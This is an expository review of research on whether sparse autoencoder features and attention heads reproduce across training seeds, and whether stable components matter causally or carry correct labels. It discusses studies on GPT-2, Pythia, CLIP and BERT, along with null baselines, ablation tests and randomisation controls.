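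The argument that high scores are attainable includes a theorem about when a dictionary is identifiable. The theorem relies on the *spark condition*, which says that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activation vector. For example, take three features in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only one feature can be active at a time, each activation vector has only one possible source. If two can be active, the vector (1, 1) could come from the first two features together or from the third alone, so the condition fails.

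By the theorem, two dictionaries must contain the same features if both satisfy the condition, both reproduce the same data exactly with at most k features active per example, and the data are varied enough. A TopK SAE activates at most k features per example by construction, and training pushes its reconstruction error towards zero.

The requirement that the examples be "varied enough" is demanding. For a dictionary of F features, the theorem relies on a special set of k × C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F. With 16 features and k = 3, this is 940,800 examples. With 16,384 features and k = 64, it is more than 10³⁰⁰. The requirement is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, the theorem offers no practical guarantee for real SAEs, which also don't reach zero error. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the requirement on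 real activations, and they treat high scores on them as empirical evidence of approximate consistency.

They also tested SAEs on synthetic data made from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with at most three active at once. The TopK SAE recovered the true features with a mean cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE. By a rough calculation, the ReLU score is close to chance, since two random sets of 16 vectors would score about 0.6 after one-to-one assignment. Unrelated vectors are often close together in only eight dimensions.

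Further synthetic tests showed that consistency can be low even when an SAE has found the true features. With 160 features to describe 80 true ones, the recovery score was 0.95 but the agreement between runs was only 0.77. The 80 spare features differed between runs, which lowered the agreement score because it compares all 160 features. They didn't affect the recovery score, which matches each true feature to only one learned feature. When the SAE had only 80 features to describe 800 true ones, both scores were low, at 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement.

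Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on real activations from Pythia-160M. TopK SAEs reached an agreement score of about 0.80. This is close to the best their settings allowed, because they tried several configurations of each type of SAE and kept the most consistent one. Agreement depended heavily on how often a feature is active. The mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common, so an SAE can have a good overall score while its rare features remain unreliable.

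Features with similar vectors also tended to have similar explanations. A language model rated how alike two matched features' explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11. The ratings used only 20 pairs from each range, but the difference is large. Researchers would therefore often give a repeatable feature the same name in both runs, though the name could be wrong both times. Song and colleagues warn that a highly consistent dictionary can produce plausible explanations that are unfaithful to the model.

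### Does the activation function explain the disagreement?

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Later results suggest neither ranking holds in general. On GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that 81% of the features in a ReLU SAE reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with about as many active features. But the ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE, so some of its stability may come from capturing less of the variance.

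*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of matched features. On Pythia-160M, their average correlation was 0.76 for ReLU SAEs and 0.69 for TopK SAEs. On the image model CLIP, TopK SAEs had the higher average, 0.63 compared with 0.53 for ReLU. These are averages over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, and the results varied considerably with both.

Studies also handle rare features differently when scoring consistency. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the standard ReLU SAE had many rarely active features with low agreement, and each counted as much towards the mean as a common feature. A different penalty, a longer training run or a smaller dictionary would change the number of these features. A consistency score therefore depends on the whole training setup, and researchers can't attribute a difference in scores to the activation function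 unless they hold the rest fixed.

The two papers' broader conclusions are easier to reconcile than their rankings. Song and colleagues show that a suitable training recipe makes the learned features depend less on the seed. Paulo and Belrose deny that SAEs uncover a universal set of features. Such a set would have to stay the same when a researcher changes the recipe as well as the seed.

Some researchers try to improve the training method itself. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1, which leaves training with fewer ways to reach different solutions.

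### Good reconstruction with near-random agreement

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 workshop paper, shows that an SAE may need more training after its reconstruction error stops falling, which is when researchers often decide that training is finished. The paper compares every consistency score with the score of random dictionaries under the same measure. In experiments with limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

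This is possible because reconstruction error depends only on the sum of the active features, and many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same sums. Longer training increased agreement between decoder vectors, but agreement on when features were active and how they affected the network improved more slowly. The same study, also presented as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends reporting these measures together because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

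The random baseline matters most for small networks. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve differential equations and reports a mean matched cosine similarity of about 0.35 between SAEs trained with different seeds. It interprets this as evidence that the seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. But in a layer with 64 dimensions, two random sets of 256 vectors would score about 0.3 after one-to-one assignment, so whether 0.35 indicates any real agreement depends on the layer's width and the number of features.

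### The same space with different axes

A low matching score can also occur when two dictionaries contain exactly the same information. Take a three-dimensional activation space. One run learns the three standard axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run learns

b₁ = (2, −1, 2)/3

b₂ = (2, 2, −1)/3

b₃ = (−1, 2, 2)/3

These vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between one of them and a standard axis is the corresponding coordinate, so it is either 2/3 or −1/3. No cosine reaches the threshold of 0.7, so the shared fraction is zero. The mean matched cosine is 0.67.

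Both sets still span the whole space, so either can reconstruct any activation vector perfectly. For example, the vector (3, 0, 3) is 3 times the first axis plus 3 times the third, and it is also 4b₁ + b₂ + b₃. The two runs encode the same information, so comparing the spaces they span would give an overlap of 1, even though none of the individual features recurs.

The threshold makes the result look more clear-cut than it is. If the threshold were 0.65 instead of 0.7, all three features would count as shared, even though the second run recovered none of the axes.

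Sparsity is supposed to determine which set is better. Reconstructing (3, 0, 3) takes two active features with the standard axes and three with the other set, so an SAE trained on many vectors of this kind should learn the standard axes. If most of the inputs were multiples of b₁, b₂ or b₃, it should learn the second set. But if the inputs were spread evenly in all directions, neither set would be sparser on average, and the random seed would determine which one the SAE learned. Individual features can therefore be identifiable in one part of activation space and arbitrary in another.

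### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. The SAEs received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their initial parameter values.

Gerasimov and colleagues took the features of one run and looked for each of them in the other 95 runs, using nearest-neighbour matching with a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one assignment gave almost the same matches. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the 95 runs in which it has a match, and the average rate was about 0.75. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between.

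Comparing two runs would have shown that some features lack a match, but not whether those features return in other runs. With 95 comparisons, Gerasimov and colleagues could estimate how often each feature reappears and compare the features that reappear most often with those that reappear least often.

Stable features more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of words with related meanings, while unstable ones more often respond to the surface of the text, such as punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. In the automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average,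 compared with 0.44% for stable features.

To see how much stable and unstable features each contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero and reconstructed the activations from the rest. They measured how much of the variance the reconstruction still explained. They also put the reconstructed activations back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the lower activity of unstable features.

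Removing the stable features did far more damage on both measures, even though, by the average frequencies, 4N unstable features are active about 1.6 times as often in total as N stable ones. Stable features tend to reach higher activations, however, so part of the difference in damage reflects how strongly they activate. The result also concerns random selections of features, so it doesn't show what would happen after removing the entire region of activation space that the unstable features cover.

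The unstable features occupied a similar region from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the stable features effectively filled about 80% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the unstable ones 59% to 65%. The strongest directions among one run's unstable features explained nearly as much of the variation among another run's unstable features as the second run's own strongest directions did.

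This kind of comparison also needs a null baseline, because a random subspace with r dimensions would explain r/768 of the variation on average, or 59% when r is 450. The agreement is therefore most informative when r is small and chance would explain little. In a separate test that supports the same conclusion, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run worked about as well on the vectors from another run.

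Gerasimov and colleagues then built synthetic data with known true features. In 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in random directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the features learned for this part of the data again spanned similar subspaces across runs.

Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain that result. If every run had placed 20 features in random directions in the plane, almost all of them would have had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.7, because a plane has so little room for directions to differ. The SAEs must have used fewer features in the plane or mixed in directions from outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues use the synthetic data to demonstrate that shared low-dimensional structure can produce unstable features, and they don't claim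 that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

The share of unstable features fell early on, then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens of training. Increasing the number of active features from 32 to 80 raised that share from 5% to 12%. By contrast, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any stable features.

Combining stable features from several runs can produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that had the highest reappearance rates. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less stable during this training, which suggests that directions with low reappearance rates help with reconstruction.

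### Similar activations with only moderately similar vectors

A feature's decoder vector shows what the feature adds to the reconstruction but not when it is active. Choi and colleagues compared both decoder vectors and activations across seeds. For SAEs trained on CLIP, they recorded each feature's average activation on each of 50,000 images, which they call the feature's footprint. They also correlated the activations of matched features across individual image patches.

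| Method | Decoder cosine | Footprint cosine | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.525 | 0.595 | 0.417 |
| TopK SAE | 0.558 | 0.696 | 0.499 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.744 |

In the TopK SAEs, matched features had an average decoder cosine well below 0.7, but their footprints had a cosine of about 0.70. Matched features therefore tend to be active on the same images even when their decoder vectors are only moderately similar. A count based on the decoder threshold would miss some of this agreement.

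The footprint score needs some caution, however, because footprints contain no negative numbers, which raises the cosine expected by chance. The correlation between activations, which subtracts the means and compares smaller units, was only 0.50. For example, two features may both respond to photographs of dogs, but one responds to the ears and the other to the fur. Similar vectors don't guarantee similar effects either. In tests on image models, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found that removing a feature had nearly the same effect as removing its match for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting.

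ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues propose, replaces the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in a single step, which is fast but often gives a poorer combination of features than the dictionary allows. ConSDL searches for a good sparse combination separately for each input before updating the dictionary. Choi and colleagues suspected that encoder errors push different runs towards different dictionaries. ConSDL scored highest on all three measures in the CLIP comparison, but it required much more computation.

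Their synthetic experiments give some reason to value consistency. Across methods and conditions, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and at 0.99 with recovery of the true activations. But the synthetic data were sparse sums of fixed directions, so there was a correct answer for the runs to agree on. Real activations may not have this structure.

Redundancy can also inflate the scores. If a dictionary contains many near-copies of the same vector, each copy is easy to match with a vector from the other run. In a version of ConSDL without a penalty for similar features, the decoder cosine on CLIP was 0.85. It fell to 0.78 when Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which made up 41% of the dictionary.

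Reproducible dictionaries can still divide concepts into features differently. On CLIP, a ReLU SAE had one feature for beer bottles and related objects. Five ConSDL features each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that feature, but only about 0.5 with one another. They responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

Features also split within ConSDL when the dictionary grew. A feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six features in a dictionary four times as large, including ones for fur, tails and puppies. Across the four models that Choi and colleagues tested, about half of the reproducible features in the small dictionary had at least two reproducible counterparts in the large one. Retraining with new seeds would support both ways of dividing the concept, so it can't show whether the network represents "golden retriever"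 as one feature or six.

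## Do stable components matter more to what the network does?

A component can be stable without mattering much to what the network does. The judge circuits in Gemma-3-12B overlapped far more than chance would predict, but restoring them recovered almost none of the change in rating. Researchers have to intervene on a component to find out whether it matters. The results differ between attention heads and SAE features, partly because some researchers retrained the network and others retrained only the extraction method.

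### Removing a component

Ablation means removing a component, running the rest of the network as usual, and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers ablate a direction v of length 1 by subtracting the part of each activation vector h that lies along it, which leaves h − (h · v)v. They ablate an SAE feature by subtracting its contribution αφ. They often ablate an attention head, a module that moves information between tokens, by setting its output to zero.

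A small change in the output after removing a component doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it. If either of two heads can do the same job alone, removing one has no effect, but removing both may severely impair performance. A large change can also mislead, because setting a component's output to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Some researchers therefore replace the output with its average value.

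Stability across retrained networks is different from stability across extractions from one network, and neither shows how much a component matters. A network can rely heavily on a part that its retrained copies lack, just as two programs can sort the same list with different subroutines and each would break without its own.

### Attention heads in retrained networks

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues retrained the network itself. Heads are built into the architecture, so there was no extraction method to retrain. Across 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, they trained 50 copies of each model with two to eight layers and five of each 12-layer model.

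They described each head by its attention pattern, a matrix that records how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token. For every head in one network, they found the head with the most similar pattern in the same layer of another network. They averaged the cosine similarities over 100 prompts and all the other networks.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and the dip was larger in deeper models. The AdamW optimiser, which keeps weights small during training, made heads in the deeper models more stable but barely changed the quality of those models' predictions.

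These scores need a null baseline, because attention patterns contain no negative numbers and the first token can only attend to itself. Suppose two heads each attend to one token at each position, and to different tokens at every position except the first. Their cosine similarity is 1/n for a prompt of n tokens, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. This may partly explain why stability fell with longer prompts.

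To measure importance, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They correlated this rise with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but the trend across layers was negative. They conclude that unstable heads in deeper layers matter more than other heads in the same layer.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each correlation is computed from 8 to 16 heads in one network, and with eight heads, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. Redundancy could also produce the result. A head with near-copies in its own layer is easy to match in another network, and removing it does little damage because the copies remain. Such a head would look stable and unimportant even if its function were essential.

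### Why SAE features can show the opposite pattern

Gerasimov and colleagues retrained only the SAE, on one fixed GPT-2, and found that removing stable features did much more damage than removing unstable ones. This doesn't contradict the result for heads, because instability means something different for heads than for SAE features. An unstable head is still a real part of its own network, and its low score means that other networks divide the computation among their heads differently. An unstable SAE feature may be only one of several ways to describe the same activity.

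SAE training also links stability to importance. A decoder vector has length 1, so removing a feature raises the average squared reconstruction error by roughly the average of its squared strength, α². Removing a feature with a strength of 10 on 0.4% of tokens adds 0.4 to the error, while removing one with a strength of 5 on 0.2% of tokens adds 0.05. Training reduces the error much more by learning the larger feature, so more runs should find it, and removing it also does more damage. Nothing comparable forces retrained networks to divide work among their heads in the same way each time.

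To compare the two results fairly, researchers would have to extract features from many retrained networks and test whether those that appear in every network have the largest effects.

### Similar performance from different features

SAEs can perform almost equally well while sharing few features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) kept three language models fixed and retrained only the SAEs, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. They counted shared features by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which uses both encoder and decoder vectors.

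BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that chooses the largest activations across a batch of inputs. On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of features with one trained on 500 million. The figure rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million.

Performance changed much less. Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is 1 if predictions are as good as with the original activations and 0 if they are as bad as with the activations set to zero. For an SAE with about 16,000 features, 80 of them active at a time, loss recovered was 0.979 with 5 million tokens and 0.987 with 500 million.

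The difference looks small because the scores are so close to 1, but the smaller run left about 60% more of the loss unrecovered. It still performed well for an SAE that shared so few features with the reference.

The overlap figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched features, and two have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which would raise the overlap. But SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds often share fewer than half their features. A second run on 500 million tokens with a new seed would show how much of the disagreement comes from the smaller dataset.

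More data alone may not make SAEs stable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs converge on the same features as the training sample grows, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the features are identifiable and that training finds an optimal dictionary.

### A stable measure of localised effects

*PhysSAE* makes a stronger claim, that features can differ between SAEs while their causal role stays the same. The study used three networks trained to solve each of six differential equations, with three SAEs trained on each network. SAEs on the same network had a mean matched cosine of 0.35, only a little above the 0.25 or so expected from two random dictionaries of this size (512 features in 128 dimensions). Only 1% to 2% of features had a match above 0.7.

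They then ablated the features that correlated best with physical quantities, such as the slope of the solution, and measured what share of the grid of positions and times contained 80% of the effect on the output. This share averaged 32% for SAE features and 59% for principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They report that this localisation was stable across retrained networks and conclude that it is a property of the network, not of a particular SAE.

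However, the low cosine similarity was measured between SAEs on one network, while the stable localisation was measured across different networks. Showing that function stays the same when the SAE changes would require measuring localisation across SAEs on the same network. The size of the variation is also unclear. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the published results list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because these include differences between physical quantities.

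The localisation may also follow from the method. The network's last layer is linear, so removing a feature changes the output at each point by

change in output = feature's activation at that point × a constant

The effect therefore has the same shape as the feature's own activation. SAE training penalises activation, so most features should be active on only part of the grid, and their effects will be localised in any network. PCA has no such penalty. Compared with other features of similar average activation, the chosen features had *less* concentrated effects for four of the six equations.

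Two features can each affect a different third of the grid, so a stable average for this measure is weak evidence that they have the same function.

### Matching dictionaries that fail on each other's networks

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which similar vectors do not work the same way. McCann trained a separate SAE on each of nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, so both the network and the SAE varied. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

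McCann then applied the SAE from one network to the activations of another. From the third layer onward, the reconstructions were worse than using the average activation for every input. Rotating the second network's activations to line up with the first's raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann fitted one rotation per layer for each pair of networks, using a single batch of activations.

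The residual stream has no preferred axes, so two networks can carry out similar computations in differently oriented coordinates. This would also help explain why Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the attention heads. They compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations.

The recovery after rotation is limited evidence of shared features, because a rotation that lines up the main directions of variance could restore reconstruction without lining up individual features. In a much smaller transformer, McCann found that an SAE could explain 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same means and correlations as the activations. Comparing when features are active is a more direct test. After rotation, the activations of the same SAE feature in the two Pythia networks had an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, compared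 with less than 0.08 before.

The high decoder cosines are also puzzling. McCann found that the rotations between networks look random. If so, features with the same role in two networks should point in unrelated directions, and the best match among 4,096 random vectors in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The cosines of 0.9 may arise because all the SAEs started from the same random vectors and moved only a little during training. They would then reflect the shared starting point rather than shared features.

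### Comparing the effects of matched features

Li compared the effects of matched features in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, retraining only the SAEs. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and found each sampled feature's match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

For each pair, Li ablated the two features separately and recorded the changes they made to the model's output, δ₁ and δ₂. The output error is

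ε = (sum of |δ₂ − δ₁|²) / (sum of |δ₁|²)

where the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If the two changes have equal size, this requires a cosine of at least 0.875 between them. A match with no effect at all would score 1.

| Setting | All pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Share of these that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
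| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

No pair passed unless both cosines exceeded 0.7, but many pairs above that threshold failed. The common standard for calling two features the same is therefore too loose to guarantee that they have the same effect. The settings also differed in sparsity, averaging 552 active features in the first and 76 in the third, so the increase from 12% to 70% can't be attributed to the layer alone.

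The controls show that passing is very unlikely by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors that stayed fixed during training. Li also trained SAEs on random data with the same correlations as the activations, and only one of 5,120 pairs passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

Another check kept every decoder vector and reassigned the encoders. Each feature then had a decoder cosine of 1 with its match but was active on different inputs, and none of the 640 pairs passed in any setting. Decoder similarity alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether two features have the same effect.

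Li also looked at what the two features add to the activations at the layer where the ablation takes place. The difference between their contributions, on the same scale as ε, is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across image patches, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activations. If r is 1 and both cosines are 0.9, the error is 0.38, which is too high to pass. If both cosines are 0.7, it is 1.02, slightly worse than a match that contributes nothing.

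Predicting a pass when the layer error was at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Most failures therefore arose because the two features added different vectors to the activations, rather than because later layers magnified a small difference. One exception was a pair with a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, which still failed on a new set of images.

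A feature without a close match might be spread over several features in the other SAE. To test this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each feature's contribution. This barely helped. In the third setting, 1,852 pairs passed instead of 1,790, and features with weak matches almost never passed.

The results partly support the link between stability and importance in SAEs. For each of five SAEs, Li compared the features that passed with their matches in all four other SAEs with 200 random sets of the same size. The passing features explained more variance in the activations than every random set for all five SAEs in the first setting, four in the second, and only one in the third.

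### A shared effect does not supply the label

Ablation can show that a repeatable component has little effect, and Li's method can show whether two versions of a component have the same effect. But neither shows what property the component encodes.

Li tested whether paired features that pass the ablation test also share a name, using photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the objects. Li named a feature after an object category if that category's outlines covered at least half of the feature's activation. More than nine in ten features got no name. Among pairs in which both features had a name, the names matched for all 201 pairs that passed the ablation test and for 29 of the 30 that failed. These cases are too few to settle the question, but they show that two features can share a name without having the same effect.

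The size of a component's effect on the output is not evidence that its label is correct. McCann built directions for sentiment and two other properties in one Pythia network and added them to the activations of the others. The directions changed the other networks' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original network's. If the networks' coordinates are rotated relative to each other, the sentiment direction probably did not represent sentiment in the other networks, even though it had a large effect on their output.

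The same problem can arise within a single network. In the earlier example, exclamation marks accounted for 80% of the squared length of the "sentiment" direction and sentiment for 20%. Ablating that direction would remove 80% of a pure exclamation-mark signal and 20% of a pure sentiment signal. The model's writing might well become less cheerful, even though most of what was removed was punctuation. Ablating the directions found from each half of the messages would have much the same effect.

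## Can a component be stable and still be given the wrong label?

A stable component can still have the wrong label, because finding the same component in each sample of inputs doesn't establish what that component responds to. To test a label, a researcher has to compare it with other labels that would fit the same data.

### A direction made mostly of message length

Suppose the positive messages in a collection also tend to be longer than the negative ones. The true mean difference is then the sum of a sentiment part s and a length part ℓ:

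μ = s + ℓ

Suppose the two parts are perpendicular and have squared magnitudes of 1 for s and 9 for ℓ, so that message length accounts for 90% of μ's squared magnitude. As in the earlier example, the total scatter is 100 and each half contains 500 pairs, so sampling error adds 0.2 to the squared magnitude of each direction. The expected split-half score is therefore 10/10.2, or 0.98.

| What differs between the two groups | Expected split-half score | Cosine between μ and the sentiment part |
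|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment and message length | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Message length only | 0.98 | 0 |

The score is practically the same whether sentiment makes up a tenth of the direction or none of it. Subtracting one half's direction from the other's explains why:

v₁ − v₂ = (s + ℓ + e₁) − (s + ℓ + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

Both s and ℓ cancel, leaving only the sampling errors. A researcher therefore cannot detect a confound that is equally present in both halves by comparing them, however many times they repeat the split.

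The researcher can expose the confound by reversing it in one half. Suppose the positive messages are longer in the first half, and the negative messages are longer by the same amount in the second. If the network responds to length the same way in both halves, the two directions are s + ℓ and s − ℓ, plus error. Their expected cosine is (1 − 9)/10.2, or −0.78. A direction that reflected only sentiment would still have an expected cosine of 0.83. The original direction would also fail the limit on length overlap that Said and colleagues used, because its cosine with the length part is 0.95.

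### One neuron with three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed early on that a clear and consistent pattern can suggest the wrong label. BERT is a Google language model that researchers often use to represent sentences. The team ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through it and recorded one activation vector per sentence at the last layer. They then looked at the sentences with the highest values on single neurons, meaning single coordinates of that vector.

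The top sentences for neuron 221 among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they were statements that began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

Neuron 221 is a fixed coordinate of the network, so it stays the same regardless of the sample or seed. The label "questions about songs" would probably also pass a split-half test, because each random half of the Quora data would contain many such questions. Only a different dataset showed that the label was too narrow.

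Other neurons also had different patterns in different datasets, with an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across the four. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random selections. But they also found one for 82% of *random directions*, so a pattern among the top sentences is weak evidence that the direction encodes a concept.

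Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences with similar content lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic.

Some directions keep part of their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily as a neuron's activation increases. It did for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. The trend went the same way in both datasets for 5.9% of pairs, about twice the share expected if the datasets were unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish these global concepts from dataset-level concepts, which hold only in the region of activation space that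 one dataset occupies. A label such as "questions about songs" may describe neuron 221 correctly on Quora but be wrong about what the neuron encodes in general.

### Features that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning

More recent work has found similar problems with SAE features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that distinguish reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the features.

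These features may therefore respond to words that often accompany reasoning. Ma and colleagues also show, in a simplified theoretical model, that a method that favours sparse descriptions can keep a simple, stable cue and discard the much more varied activity associated with the behaviour itself. If the same is true of real SAEs, choosing the most stable features could make the problem worse, because a few recurring words are easier to recover consistently than reasoning in all its forms.

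### Nine tokens for sixty prompts

An attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 found a readout that was consistent but had little to do with the prompts. The test used 60 new prompts and measured how highly the lens ranked the token GPT-2 would produce next. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers.

A pruned version of the averaged matrix, which kept only the largest 1% of its entries, beat the logit lens at seven layers. But only nine different tokens came first in its readouts across all 60 prompts, and the top five contained only generic filler such as commas and spaces. The entries left after pruning came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions, whose activations are far larger than the rest on almost any text.

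The pruned lens scored well because common tokens are often the correct answer, or close to it, whatever the prompt is about. Nobody measured its split-half agreement, but it would probably be high, since the outlier dimensions would dominate any sample of prompts. Reading the tokens revealed a problem that the ranking score didn't show.

This is limited evidence against the J-lens itself. The nine-token result applies only to the pruned version. The replication fitted its lenses to 30 prompts, and later to 150, while Anthropic's researchers used 1,000. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the comparison might turn out differently on other models.

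### Controls with untrained networks

A researcher can also run the method on an untrained network. If the result is much the same, it can't depend on anything the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced tests of this kind for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a network's classification. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

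Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when researchers randomized the network's weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a network. Simple gradient maps changed substantially, as they should. So although agreement between maps is a good sign when only the random seed changes, it is a bad sign when randomizing the weights has erased everything the network learned.

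The result can depend on how the researcher measures agreement. Integrated gradients, another popular method, produced similar-looking maps for trained and randomised networks, and the maps' absolute values remained correlated. But when Adebayo and colleagues included the sign of each pixel's value, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the classification, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

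The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer, and guided backpropagation passed. Failing on one dataset therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. When an image contains only one object, its outline may be the right thing to highlight, and a method may highlight it even when the network is randomised.

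In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs by training them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model explain 100 features per SAE and measured how well each explanation predicted which tokens activate the feature. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the explanations were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

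As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Accuracy then fell to near chance, which suggests that the features of random networks depend on each token having a consistent vector. Many of these features responded to just one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for explanations isn't evidence that SAEs have found learned features in trained networks, but they stress that their results don't show that SAEs fail to find them.

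The same control would be useful for the sentiment direction. A network with random weights still produces different activations for "thanks" and "refund". If positive and negative messages use different words, an untrained copy of the network will also produce a repeatable difference of means. If the split-half scores are similar in both networks, they aren't evidence that the trained one has learned to represent sentiment.

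Seed reproducibility may do better on this test than explanation scores, since the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a randomised GPT-2 had hardly any stable features. The two studies are not directly comparable because they used different models and SAE settings. Still, the result suggests that stability across seeds can reflect something the network learned, though it doesn't show what.

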